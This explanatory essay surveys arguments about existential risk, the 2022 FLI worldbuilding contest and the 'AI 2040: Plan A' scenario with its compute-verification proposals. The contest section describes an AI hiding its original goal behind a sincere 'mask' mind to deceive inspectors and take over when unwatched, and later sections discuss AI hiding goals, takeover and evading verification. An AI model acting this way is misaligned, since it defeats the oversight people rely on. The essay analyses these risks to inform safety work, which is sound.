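The usual hope is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is unusually high but will fall very low if we survive. Ord's numbers make sense only on a view like this. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many civilisations inventing technologies that can destroy them. Some set limits and survive, while others die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise thought that the next few centuries might be humanity's most dangerous, and that its descendants could later spread through the galaxy, where no single disaster would reach them all.

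The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this hope has too little support. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts by assuming a constant risk per century. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries if the risk is 20%, 99 if it is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. For a long future to be likely, the period of danger has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be tiny. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a perilous period of two centuries, an 11% chance if it lasts ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance if it lasts fifty.

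People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Sagan and Ord answer that humanity might grow wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail. Ord hopes, for example, that civilisation will become more united, but a state that protects only its own people already has a reason to prevent extinction. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a united world, its government would care about twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Even if the risk fell by a factor of twenty, from 20% to 1% per century, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years or so, which is a huge improvement but still far short of a million years.

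Thorstad is mainly arguing about priorities. He wants to show that people who think the risk is high can't easily conclude that reducing it has astronomical value. In a later forum discussion, he grants that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would restore that conclusion on many assumptions, though he has further replies. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that a doomed civilisation might still create an enormous amount of value before it ended. These points could justify spending on safety, but they aren't reasons to think a long future is likely.

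Uncertainty about the later risk helps somewhat more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk halves every century and an 80% chance that it stays at 1 in 6. Humanity then has a 14% chance of being alive after 10,000 years, almost all of it from the first possibility. This may be enough for an author who claims only that a long future is possible.

The reply most relevant to hopeful scenarios concerns AI, which Thorstad explicitly leaves aside. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity would face the danger from superintelligence at most once, not every century. Either nobody ever builds it, or humanity survives its arrival, or humanity dies out. If humanity survives, a benign superintelligence might remove the other dangers too, producing the sudden drop in risk that Thorstad doesn't find elsewhere. But the danger would recur if each new generation of systems had to be aligned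 again, or if a careless developer could still build a dangerous one.

### Could getting richer make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe another way the risk might fall. They start with a world that has no safety policy, where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Each level contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. Faster progress shortens the time at each level, so it lowers the summed risk if that sum is finite. If the sum is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves catastrophe certain, but permanently faster progress can sometimes make the sum finite and survival possible. Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice, because the world would then face its current risk every year forever. They imagine sending the world back to 1924 repeatedly. Each return would make it safer for a while, but it would have to live through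 the nuclear standoffs again, and eventually one would presumably end in catastrophe.

This gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. So they add a planner, who can give up some consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and x is the share they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, either directly or because the planner bans profitable but dangerous technologies. The constant δ sets the overall scale. Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. Because β is larger than α, people could make the world safer by keeping their consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. If β were not larger than α, no constant or growing level of consumption would be safe in the long run.

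As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety at first, while the risk rises with technology, but later gives up more and more, and the risk falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption exactly halves the value of the next dollar, the risk falls as in the third row of the table, and catastrophe is still certain eventually. If the value falls faster, the risk eventually shrinks by a steady percentage each year, and humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe.

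In the paper's simulation, doubling consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to about 35% of what it was, technology grows by 2% a year, and the current risk is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Most of the danger comes after the peak because the risk falls slowly, eventually taking about 170 years to halve. Jumping forward ten years in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. The 65% illustrates how the model works and isn't a forecast, because some inputs were chosen to match common estimates and others to make the curve clear.

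The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Suppose each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk. Then the total risk is the same whether people run the experiments over ten years or a hundred. If running many at once is more dangerous, going faster can raise the total, though a good planner would partly make up for this by spending more on safety. If the world were already safe, stopping before the dangerous experiments would be safest. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that where any risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this as an argument against technological pauses. But pausing one dangerous technology is different from freezing all progress,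 and the 2024 paper says that its result isn't an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

The model also assumes that policy is close to optimal, which is its least believable feature. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that states, however rich, buy dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar problem in which companies race to build AGI if the market is large enough, even though its expected value is negative. Thorstad adds that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. He also doubts that more spending always increases safety. For example, somebody could use technology for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards Earth.

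Gan applies the distinction between having a technology and developing it to AI. Spreading the same progress over more months leaves the danger of each new step unchanged and adds months in which existing systems can cause harm. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to make later systems safer. In one of Gan's calculations, a developer does safety research first and then follows the usual development path, devoting more computing power to safety as its total supply grows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan fitted these numbers to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

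### Bostrom's urn

Even a rich and careful society could make a discovery it can't handle. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large industry, but physicists before the 1930s couldn't have known that.

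According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at a cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population or something comparably bad, so some of these disasters would not be existential. He distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability:

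- Small groups or individuals gain the power to kill millions, for instance with cheap tools for engineering viruses.
- A new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, so even states that want peace have a reason to attack.
- Millions of people each do something slightly harmful and profitable, as with greenhouse gases, but the combined damage is ruinous.
- A technology has a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late. In 1954, for example, an American hydrogen bomb turned out to be more than twice as powerful as its designers expected.

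Better policing could deal with the small groups, while preventing first strikes and ruinous pollution would take an authority that can make states cooperate. Neither would help much against hidden dangers without more caution. Bostrom argues that stabilising a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would scan the recordings for signs that someone was building a forbidden weapon, and officers would step in if it found any.

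Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, poisons, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. His demand for data is fair for gradual trends, but the first black ball might not follow any trend. Even so, justifying cameras on everybody would take much more than accepting that such a ball could exist.

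### The price of a permanent safeguard

A government that could watch everyone in order to stop an engineered plague could also stop every protest. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* notes that Ord calls the result a "world in chains". He and Cotton-Barratt counted this kind of permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so an estimate of total existential risk should include the risk of tyranny along with the risks that surveillance was meant to prevent.

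Suppose universal surveillance cuts the combined risk of all other catastrophes from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000 per century, but creates a 1 in 20 chance each century that the people running the system make themselves impossible to remove. The chance of getting through 1,000 years rises from 16% to 59%, but the chance of getting through 10,000 years is still only about 0.5%, because the total risk per century is smaller but never falls any further.

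The chance that somebody captures the safeguard therefore has to keep falling as well. Several institutions could share control of it, so that none could use it alone. But if any of them could also switch it off, the original danger might return. A narrower safeguard would be easier to live with. Governments could watch only the companies that make DNA to order, or the factories that make advanced chips. This works only if the dangerous technology depends on something rare. If anyone could build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments would have to watch people instead of suppliers.

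## What did the 2022 contest for hopeful AI futures require, and how did entrants answer?

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest. Worldbuilding is the fiction writer's word for inventing a coherent and detailed setting. Entrants had to invent a plausible and attractive 2045 in which AGI already exists, and a history that leads there from 2022. The institute advertised more than $100,000 in prizes, although the ones it listed add up to at most $70,000, including $20,000 for first place. According to its *Worldbuilding competition* page, the contest had 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and twenty finalists.

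### The rules

Every entrant had to accept the same premises. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

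An entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to fourteen prompts, nearly all in fewer than 250 words
- an original piece of art, music, video or other work that isn't text.

One prompt asked how the world had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far". Another asked how it had avoided AI arms races and wars. Entrants could not answer these two by assuming that the danger had passed, as Bostrom does in *Deep Utopia*, though they could answer the prompts about wealth, life expectancy and fulfilment that way. The Future of Life Institute later added a note to its announcement, saying that it had made peace a premise so that entrants would concentrate on how to keep it. It also hoped to find policies worth advocating, since several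 of its projects had come out of a similar event in 2019.

The word limits made this aim harder to achieve. An entrant could write 2,000 words about two days in 2045 but fewer than 500 for the two answers about safety and war. The timeline had some room to say more about both topics.

Several readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought no plausible story could satisfy the premises. They argued that if AGI sped up AI research, superintelligence might follow within a couple of years. Five years after AGI, the world would then be past gradual, sector-by-sector change, and the balance of power would probably be gone. An organiser replied that they wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and that slow progress after AGI was possible. The organiser cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasts then put the chance of a gap of more than five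 years between AGI and superintelligence at about 20%. By that figure, the premises excluded most of the likely futures.

Entrants could still find loopholes. One commenter proposed a world in which an aligned AGI has already invented everything but releases its inventions slowly because people asked it to. In that world, the United States, the EU and China keep their balance of power because the AGI lets them. Another commenter pointed out that a world heading for an AI takeover in 2050 might look wonderful in 2045, when the timeline stops.

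These are four of the prizewinners:

| Entry | Authors | Prize | What gets the world to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light" | Mako Yass | First | Inspectors show leaders that an AI system expects human extinction |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley | Second | Better-run governments merge the leading AI projects after a near-war |
| "Core Central" | Seven Cambridge researchers | Second | Every government comes to rely on the same aligned AGI |
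| "Hall of Mirrors" | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith | Third | AGI exists but hardly touches the outside world |

### An accidental war and the Delhi Accords

"Peace Through Prophecy" has the most explicit chain of causes. In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, Wagner (2022) starts from the poor response to Covid-19, which he takes as evidence that current governments couldn't handle a harder problem like AI. Many people who worry about misaligned AI hope that somebody will build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Wagner thinks this is a decent first plan, but he wants a second that other people can work on in parallel, in which governments become good enough at making decisions to coordinate.

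His story begins in 2024 with a Chinese campaign for local governments to automate their administration with AI. Most provinces make mild reforms, like Estonia's online public services. A few let AI models adjust certain taxes, or use AI research assistants to compare the costs and benefits of policies. Some combine AI with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The experiments go well, so neighbouring regions and then rival countries copy them to grow as fast. Each reform also makes the next easier, because a government with better forecasts can see which further changes would be worthwhile.

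Better government doesn't prevent an arms race. In the 2030s states rush to nationalise the top AI laboratories, and armies build AI into their operations without much thought for alignment. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments. Each side's deployments trigger the same response from the other side's systems, and for about a day the United States and China both believe that the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis. Wagner calls it the Flash Crash War, after the financial crash of 2010, in which automated systems also reacted to one another too fast for people to follow.

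AI safety is now the top concern of leaders and the public, and the reformed institutions quickly identify alignment as the problem to solve. In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. Under the accords they agree to:

- merge the leading laboratories into one Alignment Project
- nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, and ban dangerous research elsewhere
- secure nuclear command systems and the technology for synthesising viruses
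- give people and companies remote access to less powerful AI, subject to approval
- cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, so that states have less reason to compete.

Wagner thinks the superpowers would sign because the far future will be too strange for anyone to say what "winning" would mean. He compares their position to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Within the project, several teams try different approaches to alignment and attack each other's work. By 2045 the project has cautiously released a few slightly superhuman systems for medicine and safety research, and it keeps its most advanced designs in secure laboratories.

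Several steps in the story could fail. Wagner himself says that the Flash Crash War isn't really caused by misalignment. Afterward, the two armies might agree that AI shouldn't advise on troop movements and still keep racing to build AGI. The reformed institutions would have to draw a lesson about alignment that doesn't obviously follow from the crisis. The talks also have to succeed while each side thinks it is under attack, and the story gives no reason why they do.

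The growth cap is also a problem because governments adopted the reforms to outgrow their rivals, and the one with the best institutions would now lose the most by accepting a limit. The veil of ignorance might persuade it if nobody could guess who was ahead, but a country that had led the AI race for ten years probably could.

Lastly, the accords come a few years before anyone discovers how to build truly superhuman AI. If the discovery had come in 2037, the reforms would have been too late. The timing matters because Wagner estimates that work on better governance might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030.

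### Could prediction markets do what the story needs?

In Wagner's 2045, Americans still elect Congress, but Congress no longer passes laws directly. It decides on an index of how well the country is doing, which includes life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders then bet on whether each proposed law would raise the index. A law passes automatically if traders expect it to raise the index, it is easy to understand, and it respects people's rights. Robin Hanson invented this system and named it futarchy.

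Hanson's design has two markets for each law. Bets in one count only if the law passes, and bets in the other count only if it fails. Traders get their money back from whichever market doesn't apply. If the index trades at 62 in the first market and 60 in the second, traders expect the country to do better with the law, so it passes.

Prediction markets have a good record on elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, and the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. AI could make forecasts much cheaper. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models it had tested predicted events better than the general public but worse than superforecasters. It estimated that models would match superforecasters around late 2026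 if they kept improving at the same pace. A government could therefore probably get thousands of decent forecasts about clinics, roads and tax rates from people, machines or both.

But the story also depends on governments using the markets, after 2038, to decide what to do about a kind of disaster that has never happened. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' good records on short-term questions didn't settle the argument about extinction.

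Markets also misprice the risk of extinction. Suppose a law that speeds up AI development would raise the index from 60 to 62, but with a 5% chance that everybody dies and the index falls to zero. The expected index with the law is 0.95 × 62 = 58.9, which is below 60, so the law makes things worse. But traders can't spend their winnings if they are dead, so they have no financial reason to care about that 5%. They will price the index at 62, and the law will pass. Congress could perhaps fix this by putting expert estimates of the risk into the index, but then experts would be making the most important judgment here instead of the market.

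A commenter on the contest announcement saw a similar problem with Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points instead of money. People who expect AI to transform everything soon have little reason to collect points that will be meaningless afterwards, so their views may be missing from the forecast.

Prices can also mislead if officials know things that traders don't. For example, if traders know that a government will adopt emergency controls on AI only if secret tests go badly, they will expect a worse future if the controls pass than if they don't, even though the controls would help. Passing laws automatically, as in Wagner's story, removes most of this distortion, but it returns if the government keeps any emergency powers. And once laws depend on an index of social trust, people will find laws that raise the index without making anybody more trustworthy.

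A comment under Wagner's post cites Lizka Vaintrob's essay *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), which advises effective altruists not to spend resources on promoting futarchy. That advice may be too strong, because Wagner also wants small experiments in places such as charter cities, which have partial legal independence, and a bad index in one city would do fairly little harm. It seems believable that prediction markets could inform ordinary policy. It is much less clear that they would get governments to take misalignment seriously, and the rest of the plot depends on that.

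### A confession from the machine

Mako Yass, a programmer and philosopher in Auckland, won first place with "To Light". The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World* (2023) describes the 2045 he imagined, in which dove-shaped drones hand out a pill that cures most diseases and some people have moved into structures around the Sun. In the interview for the institute, Yass says he entered mainly because other people called the requirements impossible and he saw holes in their argument.

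Yass assumes that training will at some point suddenly produce a system that makes its own plans in the world. If its goals are wrong, people won't get a second try. Governments would therefore have to cooperate before the disaster, with only an abstract argument to persuade them. He wants to give them something more tangible, in four steps.

1. Researchers learn to read how an AI system stores its knowledge, by searching for patterns that match facts it must have learned. If two stored items share a colour and one is above the other, they may be the sky and the ocean. Each item they identify helps them to identify more.
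2. They find the process by which the system asks itself questions, and insert their own questions there. This bypasses the parts that communicate with people and might lie.
3. They ask what the system expects to happen. If it had free access to the internet, would anything like a human still be walking around in a hundred years?
4. They take any disturbing answers to world leaders, who stop the race and form a global alliance to build safe AGI.

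Yass needs only one clear case in which a system that somebody could release predicts that its release would end in human extinction. He doesn't offer the method as a reliable test of alignment, and a reassuring answer would prove little. Researchers would also have to interpret a prediction of extinction with care, because the number of biological humans might fall if people freely chose some other kind of body.

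In a comment under the guide *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Yass points readers to an appendix where he examines his proposals in a "harsher light". His main doubt is that a capable system would expect the inspection and could build a large "mask" mind that sincerely believes it should serve humanity. A much smaller hidden part would keep the original goal and take over when nobody is inspecting the system. Researchers who sampled its thoughts would almost always find the mask. Concealing the outside world from the system probably wouldn't help, because the simplest explanation of its training data is that somebody made it. Yass says he doesn't know how to prevent this. He hopes there may be a stage when a system can make readable predictions but hasn't yet worked out that it has makers to deceive.

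If there is such a stage, one success during it would be enough for his plot. But the system that confessed would then be fairly naive, and leaders who wanted to continue could say it was confused. Even a convincing confession might not move governments. Yass also hopes that virtual reality will make collaboration across organisations so easy that arms races become difficult, but easier collaboration would not necessarily make rivals trust each other.

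Yass also doubts some of the story's politics. In it, a convention takes a week to agree on how to combine the wishes of all humanity, and he doesn't expect anything like that to happen. He wrote it that way partly because he feared that predicting endless dispute might help cause it.

### One AGI for everybody, or AGI at a distance

Entrants from two research centres at the University of Cambridge wrote "Core Central". The Future of Life Institute uses that title, but *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), an announcement by CSER, one of the two centres, calls the same world "Meraki". In this world, a series of scares about runaway AI in the 2020s leads to much more funding for alignment. Researchers then build an AGI whose general structure imitates the human brain, and develop "intent analysis", a way of finding out what the system plans to do before it does it. Living standards rise in countries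 that let the AGI help run their administration, and other countries follow. By 2043 every government uses it, and by the end of the timeline they are about to vote on forming a single state.

The economic incentive is a believable reason for countries to join once they trust the system, but until then, a government that fears whoever controls it has just as good a reason to build its own. In their interview with the Future of Life Institute, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, two of the authors, acknowledge that nobody yet has the technical specifications for intent analysis and that a system might deceive itself about its intentions. A United Nations agency with some 10,000 human staff watches for parts of the AGI that go astray, but it can't be responsible for aligning the AGI initially. Burden and Shevlin also accept that so much centralisation risks totalitarianism, and hope that people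 and AI will keep each other in check. If they don't, the world will have avoided war but created a government nobody can leave.

"Hall of Mirrors" relies on much less cooperation. According to the Future of Life Institute, it describes a world where AGI exists but has hardly any practical effect, while narrower AI systems transform everything else. Medicine improves, but people live in separate media bubbles and can't agree on what is real, and today's power structures survive in name only. The scenario is refreshing because it reaches 2045 without anyone having to found a world government or sign a major treaty. But somebody still has to keep the AGI contained for years while society's institutions fall apart. The scenario satisfies the rule that catastrophe hasn't happened by 2045, but it leaves the world in a worse position to prevent one afterward.

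### Playing on easy mode

While the contest was still open, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, objected to it on the forum. He argued that whether the future goes well depends partly on things people can't choose, such as how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves. Writers who must produce a happy ending will set these to convenient values, which he called "playing on easy mode". He compared the contest to asking for optimistic stories about Covid in January 2020, in which the virus would spread less easily and masks would work better than they really do. A government that planned around those stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to ruin businesses but too weak to stop the virus. He thought entrants should start from realistic conditions and change only what people do, even if the actions were very difficult.

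Some finalists did make convenient assumptions. In a Kenyan team's world, AGI takes the form of digital people who may be unable to think beyond a fixed speed, which would rule out an intelligence explosion. In another world, the most advanced models are so large and unwieldy that people mostly consult them like oracles. An organiser agreed with Kokotajlo that success through human action is more interesting than success through luck, and said they would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the thread and admitted that he had made the adoption of prediction markets look effortless. He also thought many contestants hadn't realised that alignment was difficult.

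Requiring entrants to assume peace was still a clever way to make them explain how war was avoided. Otherwise, they could have written about a war or ignored the question, and few would have had to think about what might stop two frightened governments from fighting. Describing an unlikely success in detail also makes sense if the aim is to find something worth attempting. One forum commenter compared this to an ambitious startup's business plan, which looks like science fiction until somebody carries it out.

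But the premise also guaranteed that every entrant would find an explanation. The institute could have received 144 stories about reaching a good 2045 even if the real chance of doing so were one in a thousand. The number of entries is therefore no evidence about the odds, and the judges' choices are little better, because every world they compared was assumed to have survived. To provide evidence about the odds, the contest would have had to let entrants conclude that they could find no believable path to a good 2045, and pay them for a good account of where their attempts failed.

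Wagner ends his post with a warning to anyone who finds his story comforting. He tried to tell the most realistic story he could under unrealistic constraints, and he doesn't think the real world will be as lucky. He writes that even in the cooperative, well-governed world he invented, humanity might still be more likely to fail than succeed at building a safe superintelligence on a short schedule.

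## How does AI 2040: Plan A get past the danger of superintelligence?

Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a hopeful scenario, on 9 July 2026. Four years earlier, Kokotajlo had complained that the contest let people play on easy mode. In *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments make decisions that delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends those decisions and predicts what would follow from them.

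Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the Americans whenever that is in their interest. Kokotajlo had asked the contest's entrants for something similar. A reader who doubts that any president would make such good choices has reason to expect a different future, but hasn't found a mistake in the story. The story would fail if China would refuse the deal, or if inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing.

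AI 2040: Plan A predicts that AI companies will build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years and that, if the companies race, people will probably lose control of the systems. Even if people keep control, a few executives or politicians could end up commanding the only superintelligences. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian magazine article, reports that members of the project's team put the chance of misaligned AI driving humanity extinct at between 10% and 30%.

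### The four principles

Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast a few weeks after the release, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published a summary with excerpts. In the interview he reduced the plan to four principles:

- **Buy time.** Prevent an intelligence explosion, so that AI improves every year at a pace people can follow.
- **Open the research.** Make companies publish how they train their systems and what their research computers are doing. Customers' conversations stay private.
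- **Spread AI widely.** Let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the best systems.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody can race faster than before.

Kokotajlo doubts that companies would set aside the time needed for safety on their own. Qubit describes a show of hands he took among about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead, or about one month. This is weak evidence, but many of these people would be working at the companies in question.

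He thinks alignment will take much longer than a month, partly because developers can't quickly tell what to fix in a misaligned system that hides its goals. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design, and each restart would add to the delay.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other is cutting corners. Open research would make that time more useful. If companies had to publish their methods, outside scientists could notice a dangerous one and press regulators to ban it. These scientists could also check which values a company was training into its systems, including any secret loyalty to its chief executive.

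Kokotajlo expects AI to spread almost automatically if nobody can race ahead in secret. Plan A would still ban new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People everywhere would use the best systems, but these would stay in data centres that governments can inspect.

### Why both governments might sign

By the late 2020s in the story, repeated scares have convinced the American government that it isn't in control of AI. Its analysts insist that China will overtake America if America slows down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. Alexander explains that China agrees because its leaders have the same fears about disruption and extinction, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

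The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. It argues that a confident, rising China might not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a downfall. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more.

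That reply only moves the reluctance from one country to the other, and both must sign the deal at once. The shared fear of losing control is a better reason to sign, because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. Kokotajlo compares AI to nuclear weapons here. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode on it by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home, but a country's own superintelligence could turn on it or help its leader take permanent power. Governments that understood this would have a reason to restrain themselves as well as their rivals.

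Kokotajlo expects the cooperation to resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, as Allied staffs were even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. The comparison shows that enemies can coordinate closely without trusting each other. But those allies were already fighting Germany, so nobody had to persuade them that it was dangerous.

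In the interview he also prefers a gentler first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to do the same. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the United States could take the first step without an agreement with anyone, although the president would still have to overrule the analysts who say that the country will lose if it slows down alone.

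### Where are the chips?

Because neither government trusts the other, the deal has to work even if one of them cheats as hard as it can. In Alexander's description, the governments take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.

The supply of new chips is the easier part to control because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, manufacture them. All are in the United States, China or places that one of the two can strongly influence. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports targeting compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), which it describes as measurable and concentrated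 among a small number of companies.

Most existing chips are in data centres so large that they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

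The search could miss some chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that at one point only four other companies in China had as many chips as High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm, and all four were major technology companies. An inspector who searched only the obvious firms would have missed High-Flyer. Sales records would probably have revealed its chips, which its founder also discussed openly in interviews, but such records would help much less in finding smuggled chips.

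The danger from the missing 1.5% depends partly on how quickly a covert effort could use it to reach an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company with 15% of the world's chips could get there in one year. If progress depended only on compute, a covert effort with 1.5% would need ten years. The numbers in this example are invented, but Alexander says the project's own calculation gives somewhat more than a decade.

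If published research doubles what each chip can do every year, then in a little over three years the hidden chips would be as useful as the company's were at the start. So publishing research makes companies easier to supervise, but it also helps a covert project. In the scenario, governments respond by getting most of their progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. Companies also have less reason to look for new methods if they can't keep them secret. This helps, but people make discoveries for other reasons too. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and its competitors built on it.

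*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who asks what would happen if a covert project developed an AI design modelled on the brain. It answers that sudden, huge improvements that work with far less compute than the leading systems use seem rare. This is a good reason to think any particular year is safe, but over ten years a single exception might be enough. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that the team remains substantially uncertain about them.

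### Could inspectors tell what a data centre is doing?

It is easier to locate a chip than to tell what it is computing. A company could use the same chips to answer customers' questions and later to train a forbidden model. Verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, therefore has to distinguish these uses without revealing every trade secret to a rival.

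In large-scale training, thousands of chips keep sending each other large updates to the model, while answering a question mostly requires them to take in some text and send some out. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes per second, text would get through easily, but an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a million megabytes and would take almost 28 hours to send. A cheat could compress the updates or send fewer of them, so the limit would slow secret training but not rule it out.

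*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check the computations themselves. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence.

1. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the chips.
2. The operator commits to these records before learning which ones the inspectors will examine, so it can't alter them afterwards.
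3. Inspectors pick some records at random.
4. Equipment with no outside connection runs those computations again and compares the results.

Inspectors can catch large-scale cheating by checking a small sample of records. If they examine one record in a thousand, someone who falsifies a single record will almost certainly get away with it. Someone who falsifies 5,000 has a chance of escaping of 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7%. This is the same survival formula as before, applied to the cheat's repeated small risks of being caught. Secret training on a large scale would require many false records.

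The method mainly shows that the operator ran the program it declared. Someone must still decide whether that program is allowed. One solution is to permit only models approved in advance, but deciding what to approve may be harder. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) identifies drawing the line between harmless and dangerous AI activity as a particular difficulty for any treaty. Repeating the computations on the inspectors' equipment could also expose a company's methods. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents. The designers treat it as a fallback if the technique matures.

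Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years, and he has recommended grants to organisations building it. Other work on verification partly supports this. The UN brief says that inspectors could check the amount, use and rough location of compute now or in the near future. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds some agreements workable, but he expects severe political trouble over AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A mostly avoids that problem by concentrating on large data centres.

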